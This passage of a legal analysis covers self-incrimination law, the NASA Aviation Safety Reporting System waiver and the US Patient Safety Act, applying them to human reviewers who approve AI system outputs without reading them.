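Courts make an exception when the pressure really comes from the government. Most of the useful cases come from finance, where companies often investigate their own staff to get better treatment from prosecutors.

In *United States v. Stein*, the accounting firm KPMG faced possible indictment for selling illegal tax shelters. Under Justice Department policy at the time, prosecutors were supposed to consider whether a company was paying the legal fees of employees who seemed guilty. KPMG had normally paid such fees, but it now capped them, made them conditional on cooperation, and stopped paying them for anyone who was indicted. When an employee refused to talk, prosecutors told KPMG, which then threatened to fire the employee or stop paying their fees.

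Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled in 2006 that the government was responsible for this pressure, and excluded statements by two of the employees. He refused the same request from others because they had not shown that the threat made them talk. A year later he dismissed the charges against 13 defendants, and in 2008 the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal. It relied on the defendants' right to a lawyer rather than their right against self-incrimination, but it too held that KPMG's conduct on legal fees counted as the government's.

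*United States v. Connolly* was about an internal inquiry at Deutsche Bank into the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The bank's outside lawyers interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, several times, and he would have lost his job if he had refused to take part. In 2019 Judge Colleen McMahon found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank. The government had told the bank's lawyers what to look into and had received regular reports from them. McMahon therefore treated Black's statements as compelled under *Garrity*.

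McMahon accepted Black's argument but let his conviction stand because prosecutors had not used the interviews at trial or built their case on them. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2022, on the separate ground that the government had not proved that the bank's LIBOR submissions were false.

These rulings leave an ordinary internal inquiry outside the exception. An insurer that discovers nominal approvals, interviews its reviewers under threat of dismissal and then decides on its own to give the results to a prosecutor has not acted for the government. The reviewers would need evidence that officials steered the interviews. That evidence is in correspondence between the company and the prosecutors, and Black's lawyers had to fight to get it. A company that wants a lenient settlement can also guess what prosecutors would like without anyone telling it.

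### Testimony compelled by a foreign regulator

The case of *United States v. Allen* started with interviews in London. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) questioned Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, two former employees of the Dutch bank Rabobank, about LIBOR. They had to answer or risk imprisonment. The FCA was bringing a case against a former colleague of theirs, Paul Robson, and showed him their testimony. He read it closely and took notes. Robson later pleaded guilty in the United States and became an important witness against Allen and Conti.

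A jury convicted them, but the New York appeals court reversed the convictions in 2017 and dismissed the charges. It held that American prosecutors may not use compelled testimony against a defendant at trial, even if a foreign government lawfully compelled it. It then applied *Kastigar* to Robson. Prosecutors had to prove that reading the defendants' testimony had not shaped Robson's own, and Robson's assurance alone was not enough.

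*Allen* matters for AI oversight because a company may use one system in several countries, and a regulator in one country may question staff whom another country wants to prosecute. Under *Allen*, if a regulator compels one reviewer to testify and passes the transcript to the rest of the team, prosecutors may be unable to use any of them as witnesses against that reviewer. This protects the reviewer and gives prosecutors a reason to keep regulators away from their witnesses.

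British law already stopped prosecutors from quoting such answers directly at a trial in Britain, largely because of the European Court of Human Rights' 1996 decision in *Saunders v. United Kingdom*. Ernest Saunders had run the drinks company Guinness during a takeover battle in which it illegally supported its own share price. Government inspectors interviewed him nine times, and he faced up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors read the transcripts to the jury over three days.

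The court found that this had made the trial unfair. It accepted that inspectors could compel answers for their own inquiry, but not that prosecutors could then use them to convict the person who gave them. Many of the answers were not confessions, but that made no difference, because prosecutors can hurt a defendant by using an innocent-sounding answer to attack other parts of the defendant's story. Vasquez's statement about the tablet is an example of an answer that admits nothing and still does damage.

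*Saunders* concerned questions from state inspectors, so it does not settle what happens when a private employer makes the threat. Unlike *Kastigar*, it also does not clearly prevent prosecutors from following up leads in compelled answers.

### Can a duty to report compel self-incrimination?

Laws and company policies increasingly require people to report incidents. If a reviewer caused an incident by approving something without reading it, these rules seem to require a confession.

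American courts have mostly upheld reporting duties that apply to the general public. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required any driver in an accident that damaged property to stop and leave a name and address. The driver argued that the law forced him to give evidence against himself. The Court rejected this by five votes to four, but no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices reasoned that the law was meant to help settle civil claims, applied to all drivers, and required only neutral facts. Three years earlier, in *Marchetti v. United States*, the Court had ruled against the government over a law that made professional gamblers register with the tax authorities. Nearly everyone who had to register was committing a crime under state law, so registering was close to confessing.

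A duty to report serious AI incidents would probably fall nearer to *Byers*, because it covers a lawful business and most incidents involve no crime. But the content of the form matters too. "The system refused 40 valid claims on Tuesday" is a neutral fact about an event. The question "Did the reviewer open each file?" calls for one person to admit to something, so a reviewer who had to answer it to a government agency could probably refuse.

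Operators would have to refuse to answer openly, by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. In *Garner v. United States* (1976), a man had described himself as a gambler on his tax returns, and prosecutors used the returns to convict him of a gambling conspiracy. The Supreme Court allowed this because he could have claimed the privilege on the returns and had not. Most people who fill in an incident form will not think to claim it, and anyone who claims it on one question roughly reveals the answer.

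Many reporting laws put no duty on the reviewer. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, will require the deployer to report serious incidents. An American company has no privilege against self-incrimination, so it could not refuse a similar duty on that ground. It would get the facts from its staff under its own policies and could dismiss anyone who stayed silent. The law on private employers would then apply again.

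By the same reasoning, what RaDonda Vaught told the hospital's risk managers in their calls was probably not compelled in the constitutional sense, however little choice she felt she had. Hospital policy required her to report, but Vanderbilt is a private institution, and nothing in the record suggests that prosecutors or police were directing its managers in the days after the death. Tennessee's general requirement that hospitals report neglect would be unlikely to change that, because in *Stein* and *Connolly* officials had intervened in the treatment of particular employees.

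A legislature can avoid the problem by granting use immunity for answers given under the duty, or by restricting who may see them, as England does with its protected investigations of healthcare incidents.

### Why silence may protect an operator less than they expect

The privilege covers what the government forces a person to communicate, not evidence that already exists. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect the contents of voluntarily prepared business papers, because the government did not compel anyone to write them. The European court similarly held in *Saunders* that the right to silence does not extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood and breath samples or documents seized under a warrant.

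The privilege is less likely to protect a system log than a diary. Software writes the log automatically, the employer or vendor stores it, and the company has no privilege to withhold it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate that employee.

The Tempe investigators had a lot of this material. The car had recorded its speed, its steering and everything its sensors detected. The tablet had recorded that nobody was using it, and the camera had filmed Vasquez's eyes. Police obtained the streaming records from Hulu with a search warrant, as CBS News reported. Even if she had said nothing to anyone after the crash, prosecutors would have known where she was looking, for how long, and what her phone was playing. By talking, she also gave them an inaccurate account to compare with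 the records.

A prosecutor could likewise use the claims reviewer's log to prove that 380 files went unopened, without hearing from the reviewer.

The log cannot show that the reviewer had noticed bad recommendations and knew that others were going through, so silence would still keep this from the prosecutor. In Vaught's case, her admissions about what she had noticed were the part of her statements most useful to prosecutors. A reviewer facing a charge that depends on knowledge or recklessness has good reason to talk to a lawyer before talking to anyone else.

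But a reviewer who stays silent also leaves out facts that would help their case, such as who set the quota and whether anybody complained about it. As in Vaught's case, no log contains these facts. Vasquez's colleagues could describe how the job changed when Uber removed the second person, and the NTSB took that change seriously. A reviewer whose employer kept no record of such things may have to choose between explaining them and protecting themselves by staying silent.

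The privilege is also weaker outside the criminal courts. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court let a prison disciplinary board count a prisoner's silence against him, and noted that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid such inferences in civil cases. If a patient sues the claims reviewer over a refused treatment and the reviewer will not answer questions, the jury may often assume that honest answers would have hurt the reviewer's case. Many licensing boards can draw the same inference, and a private employer can dismiss a reviewer who will not answer.

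## The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) lets American pilots who make a mistake describe it to NASA, which removes their names and keeps no record of who they were. The agency that questioned Rafaela Vasquez, by contrast, printed her answers in a public report. ASRS also spares pilots the usual penalty if they meet certain conditions. It has run for 50 years, and railways, hospitals and fire services have modelled their own systems on it.

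### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the United crew reported this to their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned all its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

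The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them and waived some penalties. But people in aviation distrusted a programme run by the agency that could punish them, as Reynard, a former director of the ASRS, explains (*The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA began doing so on 15 April 1976, with FAA funding.

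### What happens to a report

1. The reporter fills in a form, online or on paper. There are separate versions for pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. To qualify for the waiver, they must send it within ten days of the violation, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with the reporter's name attached. The FAA receives both kinds.
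3. An analyst may telephone the reporter with questions, but may not check the story with anyone else.
4. If the report describes a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to an organisation that can fix it.
5. NASA deletes the names of people and companies. It date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
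6. NASA destroys the original. Selected reports go into a public database.

A report is therefore confidential at first and anonymous afterwards. NASA can ask follow-up questions while it knows who the reporter is, and later it has no name to leak or surrender. The reporter keeps the proof of filing. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the advisory circular that sets out the current terms, states that nobody has breached confidentiality since NASA took over.

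### The waiver's conditions

Reporters get two protections. The first is a regulation, 14 CFR 91.25 (*Aviation Safety Reporting Program*), which forbids the FAA from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents or crimes. This resembles derivative-use immunity, but it binds only the FAA.

The other protection is the penalty waiver in the circular. The FAA may still record a finding that the reporter broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if:

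- the violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate"
- it did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the five years before the event
- the person proves that they sent NASA a written report within the ten days.

The circular does not promise to waive revocation of a licence. Because the finding stays on record, someone who uses the waiver normally cannot use it again for five years, though they can file any number of reports.

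The waiver also applies when the FAA discovers the violation in some other way. The system therefore combines secrecy with a waiver that still holds if the secret gets out, which is the combination that made reporting worthwhile in the invented model of the claims reviewer's choices. But the FAA cannot waive dismissal by an employer, a civil suit or a prosecution.

### How courts read "inadvertent"

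Pilots can appeal FAA penalties to the NTSB, and then to a federal court. Several of these appeals have depended on what counts as "inadvertent".

In July 1979, a Western Airlines crew landed a Boeing 737 in Buffalo, Wyoming, instead of Sheridan. Neither pilot had flown to Sheridan before, and each thought the other had. The captain, Lowell Ferguson, did not use the navigation aids that would have identified the airport, and realised the mistake only when the nose wheel sank into the ground beyond the runway. The Ninth Circuit upheld his 60-day suspension in *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1982). It held that reckless conduct is not inadvertent, even though Ferguson had not knowingly landed at the wrong airport.

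The court defines conduct as inadvertent only if it involves no "purposeful choice". Someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee acts inadvertently, but someone who leaves the cup on the edge of a table does not, even if they never meant it to fall. By the same test, a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude after misreading the instruments qualifies for the waiver, but one who chose not to look at them does not.

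One flight can involve both inadvertent and deliberate violations. Richard Booher ran out of fuel, landed safely on a South Carolina highway, filled up with car petrol and took off again. He then filed a report with NASA. A judge waived his 30-day suspension for running out of fuel but not his 40-day suspension for using the wrong kind, because he had chosen to use it. In *Booher v. U.S. Dept. of Transportation* (1994), the Fourth Circuit upheld both parts of the decision.

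Richard Boeta flew a business jet in airspace where aircraft fly closer together than usual, which requires special authorisation. A company he worked with had given up its authorisation for the jet without telling him. The NTSB refused the waiver because he "chose not to check". In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one. The majority found that no rule required him to check the authorisation before each flight, that the company should have told him, and that pilots would report less if the FAA did not honour its promise. The dissenting judge thought that Boeta had good reason to doubt the authorisation, so flying without checking was a choice.

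Conduct can also be neither deliberate nor inadvertent. *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, by the law firm Shackelford, describes one such case, in which the NTSB refused the waiver although the violation was not deliberate. The pilot has to show that the violation was both not deliberate and inadvertent, so doubtful cases tend to go against the pilot.

### Reports that go through the airline

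Many airlines run their own schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the labour union handles the reports, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Best Practices for Airline Safety Event Review Committees*. If the committee accepts a report, the employee normally faces no FAA penalties or company discipline, but may need retraining. The committee can also accept late reports (FAA's *AC 120-66C*, 2020). Since 2018, federal law has presumed that a voluntary safety report meets the criteria for acceptance (FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*).

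ASAP does not protect people who show an intentional disregard for safety, commit crimes, misuse drugs or alcohol, or intentionally falsify records. The Transportation Department's Inspector General audited the programme after an FAA inspector complained that a committee had accepted a report about a fatal accident (*FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009)). FAA guidance did not clearly define "intentional disregard for safety", and committee members had trouble interpreting it. The Inspector General found "inconsistent use and potential abuse" and told the FAA to emphasise that ASAP was not an amnesty, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2009).

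An airline's committee can fix the airline's own problems, which NASA cannot do. But NASA warns that companies may suppress information that makes them look bad, and that employees may be less candid. If an insurer created a similar committee, managers who had set the quota might help decide whether to accept a report about it.

### Just culture in European law

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, makes just culture a legal rule in aviation. Pilots, engineers, controllers and others must report specified serious occurrences within 72 hours, and can report other safety concerns voluntarily. The regulation defines just culture as one in which people are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated.

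Under the regulation, a member state must not bring proceedings over "unpremeditated or inadvertent" infringements that it knows about only because somebody reported them, though national criminal law takes priority. This protection is narrower than the American waiver, which still applies when the regulator has another source. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and this rule does not require the conduct to be inadvertent.

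Both protections have the same exceptions. They do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover anyone who manifestly and seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails in their professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety.

People who knowingly take a routine shortcut fall between honest error and recklessness. The American waiver generally excludes them because they chose to take the shortcut. The European rule for employers may protect them, depending on how obvious and serious the risk was, and on whether breaking a rule that everyone breaks is "wilful". Workers whose employer taught them the shortcut can also argue that they followed their training.

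*Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (Franchina, 2023) asks whether an air traffic controller would be liable for following a wrong suggestion from an AI system. Franchina argues that placing all the responsibility on the human overseer would be unfair, and that just culture can take account of AI without a new definition. That argument is more useful to a controller who considered the suggestion than to one who accepted it without reading it.

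### What the reports have achieved

In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alerts, 108 of which drew a response (*NASA aviation safety reporting system*). By April 2026 the totals were more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

Most known fixes are small. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. The FAA promised to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives both examples and notes that the system cannot correct problems itself.

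NASA also credits the reports with contributing to bigger changes. One was the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. Another was renaming the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring", to make clear that watching is a job. This is NASA's own account of its influence, but thousands of first-hand reports plausibly helped.

The number of reports cannot show how often mistakes happen, because reporting is voluntary. Suppose an airline's crews make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 10 per cent of them, then make 500 the next year and report 30 per cent. Reports rise from 100 to 150 even though errors have halved.

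A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. Reports to ASRS fell 39 per cent, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet. In 2025, ASAP reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests seasonal effects, better safety or lower participation as possible reasons. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) gives lower participation as the more likely explanation, because reports to NASA stayed high.

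It is even harder to show that immunity prevents accidents. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and warning systems have improved too, and no comparable country had all of these improvements without the waiver. Reynard concedes that it is "impossible to document a non-event", but thinks it reasonable to believe that the system has saved lives.

In July 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver, which is the nearest thing to an experiment on its effect. Reports continued. They had started at about 400 a month, and they averaged about 1,300 a month over the first 19 years, for a total of 297,000. This suggests that the broader waiver was not essential, though air traffic was growing and the scheme was becoming better known. Reynard thinks a reporting system could conceivably start without any waiver, but not without a ban on using the reports against the people who send them.

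### Does immunity reward carelessness?

The waiver's conditions address much of the concern that pilots who expect to escape punishment may take less care. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, so a pilot cannot plan to use it. It also excludes accidents, and a pilot cannot know in advance that a mistake will not end in one. A pilot whose mistake reveals incompetence can still lose their licence, and one with a recent violation on record can still be suspended.

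But the objection is partly right, because the waiver covers ordinary carelessness. Booher took off without enough fuel, lost both engines and had to land on a road. The waiver spared him a 30-day suspension, even though he had told an FAA inspector that contaminated fuel was to blame, which the judge did not believe. The FAA cannot see what a pilot wrote to NASA, so it has no practical way to make the waiver depend on a candid report.

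Whether the waiver is worth granting depends on how many of these mistakes the FAA would have caught anyway. If the FAA would never have discovered a mistake, it gains a report and gives up no punishment. It gives up more in cases like Booher's, where a police officer found the plane beside the highway. Nobody can measure how much care pilots would take without the waiver, so the evidence does not rule out some loss of deterrence, though the exclusions make a large loss unlikely.

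Pilots also have a reason to be careful that claims reviewers lack, since they are on the plane.

### The claims reviewer under the aviation rule

Suppose an insurance regulator copied the FAA's waiver word for word, and the reviewer in the invented example reported the 380 unread approvals a day.

The reviewer would probably fail the "inadvertent" condition, because approving a file without opening it is very close to the court's example of a pilot who chooses not to look at the instruments. *Boeta* would not help the reviewer much. Boeta won largely because no rule required him to check, whereas checking is the whole purpose of the reviewer's signature. The reviewer could argue that a quota of 72 seconds per file left no real choice, but a strict tribunal would probably point out that they could have refused to sign or signed fewer files.

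The waiver would cover mistakes in the 20 files that the reviewer opened. Misreading a scan report and approving a wrong denial, for example, would be inadvertent. The waiver would not cover approving denials without opening the files, which is the practice the regulator most needs to hear about.

The ten-day limit is also a problem because it suits a single event, not a routine. In a year of 250 working days, the reviewer approves 95,000 files unread. A ten-day window contains at most eight working days, so it covers at most 3,040 of those approvals, or about 3 per cent. The reviewer would still meet the five-year condition, because it counts earlier findings rather than earlier violations.

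Even confidentiality might fail, because NASA forwards reports of crimes with the reporter's name attached. Its examples are hijacking, bomb threats and drug running (NASA), which suggests it means serious offences. But Reynard defines the excluded crimes by reference to Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which also makes false statements an offence. If a nominal approval counted as a false statement under such a law, the scheme would pass the reviewer's confession to prosecutors.

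In aviation, a mechanic gives nominal approval by signing for an inspection they did not do. FAA rules prohibit intentionally false entries in maintenance records, and a mechanic who makes one can lose their licence. Mechanics can report to NASA, but the waiver would not cover an intentionally false entry. So aviation does not offer a tested way to protect people who knowingly sign for checks they skipped.

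### How a regulator could reword the rule

One option is to return to the FAA's original approach. As Reynard describes it, the 1975 waiver excluded crimes, accidents, reckless operation, wilful misconduct and gross negligence, but did not require the violation to be inadvertent. A knowing shortcut that was not reckless might have qualified. But people could still dispute whether 380 unread approvals a day amount to gross negligence, and a reviewer who is unsure of being protected will probably not report.

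A regulator could instead describe the situation it wants to hear about. For example, it could waive penalties for a nominal approval if:

- the reporter did not set the workload or choose the system
- the employer required the practice, or knew about it and let it continue
- the reporter did not know, when signing, that the particular decision was wrong
- the reporter came forward before learning of any investigation.

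These conditions would cover the claims reviewer but not the manager who set the quota. They would also exclude a reviewer who opened a file, saw that the denial was wrong and signed it anyway. The waiver would have to cover the whole period of the practice, not just the last ten days.

Employers could exploit a waiver this broad. An insurer might tell new staff to sign everything and file a report each year, so that nobody would ever be punished. To prevent this, the waiver would have to protect only the individual and leave the insurer fully liable, and the regulator would have to be able to act on the report. Under NASA's procedure it could not, because the company's name is deleted. This does little harm when the problem is a confusing chart that every airline uses, but the regulator needs the name when one company has set an impossible quota. A scheme for reviewers would have to keep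 the employer's name and remove only the reporter's, which gives less protection in a small team, where the reporter is easier to identify.

The FAA's experience also suggests that a generous waiver can be hard to keep. The FAA narrowed its waiver in 1979, and Reynard reports general agreement that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting programme. A regulator might therefore start with a limited trial, or let each person use the waiver only once.

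The rule would also have to cover what happens after the report. A pilot who reports a wrong altitude has already landed, but the reviewer goes back to another 400 files. If the waiver covers only past approvals, the reviewer must either refuse to sign and risk their job or commit new violations that the regulator now knows about. The regulator could extend the waiver for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while it inspects the insurer. It could also forbid the insurer from punishing anyone who slows down enough to read the files.

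## The US Patient Safety Act and reports about clinical AI

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, the main federal law on error reporting in American healthcare, keeps certain reports out of court and away from licensing boards. It does not excuse the conduct they describe, whereas the FAA's waiver spares a pilot the penalty for a mistake. Its protection also does not depend on whether the reported conduct was inadvertent, so it can cover a report from a clinician who knowingly approved an AI system's outputs without reading them.

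Congress passed the Act in 2005, after the Institute of Medicine's 2000 report *To Err Is Human* called for hospitals to collect and study accounts of errors. An earlier federal law on peer review, in which doctors assess each other's work, had not made the resulting documents privileged (The Federal Lawyer, 2013). The American Health Law Association (2022) describes the Act's aim as a "culture of safety" based on voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting.

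### How a report becomes privileged

Under the Act, hospitals and other providers can send reports to a patient safety organization (PSO), which analyses them and advises on prevention. A PSO can be a private company, a non-profit or a public body. The federal health department lists PSOs but does not fund them. There were 108 PSOs in 2023, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the department's inspector general.

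The privilege covers what the Act calls "patient safety work product". A record, analysis, or written or oral statement qualifies if it could improve the safety, quality or outcomes of care and a provider both developed it for reporting to a PSO and reported it. A provider's internal deliberations also qualify when they are part of its "patient safety evaluation system", the process it uses to collect and manage information for the PSO. A "provider" can be an institution, such as a hospital or pharmacy, or an individual professional, such as a doctor.

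Whether a statement is privileged therefore depends as much on where it is recorded and sent as on what it says. Suppose a nurse almost gives a patient the wrong drug. The nurse's description of this in the hospital's reporting system is privileged if the hospital sends it to its PSO, but the same words in the patient's chart are not privileged.

### What the privilege blocks

No court or agency can subpoena patient safety work product in a civil, criminal or administrative case unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. A patient who sues the hospital cannot demand it, and a licensing board cannot use it in a disciplinary hearing. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses work product faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure if the material identifies a provider, a patient or the person who made the report.

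The Act separately protects the reporter's job. A provider may not take "an adverse employment action" against someone for reporting in good faith, either directly to a PSO or to the provider with the intention that the report go to a PSO. Adverse actions include dismissal, a refused promotion, and a bad evaluation for credentialing or licensing. The employee can sue for reinstatement and back pay.

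This protection forbids punishment only when it is "based upon the fact that" the person reported, and only if the report was meant to reach a PSO. A doctor who complains to a manager about an AI tool without intending the complaint to reach a PSO would have to rely on some other whistleblower law.

### Original records and criminal cases

The privilege does not cover medical records, billing information, "any other original patient or provider record", or information that exists separately from the patient safety evaluation system. Sending a PSO a copy of one of these records, such as a chart or a computer log, does not make it privileged.

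Work product can be used in a criminal case, but only after a judge examines it in private and finds that:

- it contains evidence of a criminal act
- it is material to the case
- the information is not reasonably available from any other source.

The last condition helps a clinician when the hospital's computers have recorded what the clinician did, because prosecutors can get that information elsewhere. It helps much less with what the clinician knew at the time. RaDonda Vaught admitted to investigators that she had not read the name on a vial. If a nurse admitted this only in a report to a PSO, a prosecutor could argue that no other source existed.

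A second exception lets people give work product to the police without a judge's approval if they reasonably believe that it relates to a crime and that the police need it for law enforcement. This exception lifts the duty of confidentiality but not the privilege, so prosecutors still need a judge's approval to put the report before a jury. But the police can read the report, and the Act does not expressly stop them from following up what they learn. The FAA's rule on pilots' reports does restrict such follow-up.

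Finally, the hospital can release a report that identifies providers if every provider it identifies agrees. This gives a doctor named in the report some control over its release, but the hospital can also block release if the doctor later wants to use the report to show a court that they had warned about the workload.

### Two courts, two readings

In 2012 an Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege against a licensing authority, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, which had subpoenaed the pharmacy chain Walgreens for its incident reports on medication errors involving three pharmacists. The court held that Walgreens did not have to hand over the reports, because it had shown that it created them for its PSO and sent them there. Vaught lacked this protection when the nursing board used her own account against her, though she had given that account outside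 any such reporting system.

Florida's Supreme Court read the Act more narrowly in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. The family of Marie Charles, who had suffered a severe neurological injury, asked for the hospital's reports, and the hospital claimed some of them were privileged because it had put them in its patient safety evaluation system. The court ruled against the hospital, reasoning that the reports were not patient safety work product because Florida law already required the hospital to create and keep them.

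If a state required hospitals to record every failure of human review of AI, a court that followed the Florida decision in *Charles* might treat a clinician's account of approving AI output without reading it as one of those required records. The clinician would then lose the privilege, even though the law was meant to expose nominal approval and the clinician is the person best able to describe it. A legislature could avoid this by requiring hospitals to record only the facts of the incident and leaving the clinician's own account to the PSO.

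Conflicting decisions also make hospitals cautious. In a 2019 study, the HHS inspector general found that uncertainty about the law was a challenge for about a quarter of the hospitals that worked with a PSO. In 2025, the inspector general heard that some hospitals still avoid PSOs for this reason, and that state inspectors have sometimes asked for privileged material. The 2025 review drew on interviews with only four hospitals and five PSOs, so it doesn't show how common these concerns are.

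Experts at a patient advocacy group told the inspector general about the opposite danger, that a hospital might report an event to a PSO only to keep it from the patient's family. A hospital that gives the staff who review its AI's output an impossible workload would be tempted to do the same. The Act limits this abuse because it doesn't protect original records, so the family can still get the chart, but the chart will not show why nobody looked at the scan.

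National learning has also been disappointing. PSOs can contribute to a federal database, but only three of the 44 that reported working with hospitals did so in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO said it alone collects about 500,000 a year.

### How much harm hospitals fail to capture

Two federal studies started from patients' records instead of staff reports, so they could count unreported events. For HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), nurses and doctors reviewed the records of 780 randomly selected Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient, not always through error. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event.

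The answers covered 293 events at 189 hospitals. Staff had reported 40 of these events, and the study estimated a national reporting rate of 14 per cent. They had reported only two of the 18 most serious events, which caused death or permanent disability. Every hospital had a reporting system. Some hospitals may have withheld reports from the investigators because they feared liability, which would make the true rate somewhat higher.

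The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, studied patients who left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions in 2023 about 266 events. They had missed 49 per cent of the events, and the investigators could not tell whether they had captured another 16 per cent. The hospitals had captured the remaining 94, or 35 per cent.

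Part of the fall in missed events from 86 to 49 per cent, which TechTarget treats as an improvement, probably comes from a change in what the investigators counted. The 2012 study counted only incident reporting systems, whereas the follow-up also counted other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54 per cent of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40 per cent. These figures do not show that staff had become more willing to report.

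Hospitals often did not act on the events they captured. Of the 48 captured events on which the investigators had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events to outside authorities, and they reported five. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* calls this a significant discrepancy.

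### How much of the silence is fear

In the 2012 study, hospital administrators thought that staff had not seen 62 per cent of all the events as reportable. In many of these cases there had been no visible error, or the harm was slight, common or a known side effect. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff usually report, and administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would report them. Fear of blame was not among the reasons the administrators gave.

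If fear explained all of that 25 per cent and a perfect privilege removed that fear, the share of events reported would rise from 14 to 38 per cent by the study's own calculation, and hospitals would still miss most of the harm. That figure is only a rough upper limit, because administrators may not know what their staff fear, and a frightened nurse can say that the event did not seem reportable. But the 2025 study supports the same conclusion. In 46 per cent of the missed events, staff did not consider what had happened to be harm.

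Staff surveys nevertheless show that fear is common. In the 2021 federal survey mentioned earlier, nearly half of hospital staff thought that their mistakes were held against them. The *Surveys on Patient Safety Culture (SOPS) Hospital Survey 2.0* (2024), from AHRQ, the federal agency that oversees the PSO programme, drew on 445 hospitals. Of its 284,036 respondents, 64 per cent gave positive answers about whether their hospital treats staff fairly after mistakes and learns from them, according to *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores* by AONL, which represents nurse leaders. The rest include people with no firm view. The two surveys' figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

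These surveys measure what people expect, while the inspector general's studies count events, so their findings are compatible. Fear may be widespread and still account for a minority of unreported events, because many staff never consider whether to report. Fear probably matters more when staff would be reporting their own mistake than when, for example, a nurse would be reporting a patient's infection, which involves no admission of fault.

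Like the events in the 2012 study, nominal approval of AI outputs is easy to overlook because it happens constantly and usually nothing visibly goes wrong. A doctor who accepts an AI-written summary unread may not think of it as an event. A privilege would not change that, but a hospital could help by listing "approved without review" on its incident form. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews in 2012 had a list of events that staff must report.

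### What the 2025 guidance says about AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance for healthcare organisations that use AI. One of its seven elements is "voluntary, blinded reporting" of AI safety events. Under the guidance, hospitals should record these events in their own incident systems and, where appropriate, send anonymised details to a PSO or a similar body. If the tool is a regulated medical device, they should also use the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reporting channels.

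The guidance mentions unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update as things to report, all of which are failures of the tool. Someone could report a missed review under the scheme, but the guidance does not call for such reports, even though it says that reporting emphasises the importance of keeping humans in the decision-making process.

The reports are "blinded" mainly to outsiders. The guidance says that reporting can spread information without compromising patients' privacy or revealing which organisation it came from. But a clinician's first report normally goes to the hospital, which may know who wrote it. The guidance does not provide immunity or protection from retaliation, and could not, since it is not law.

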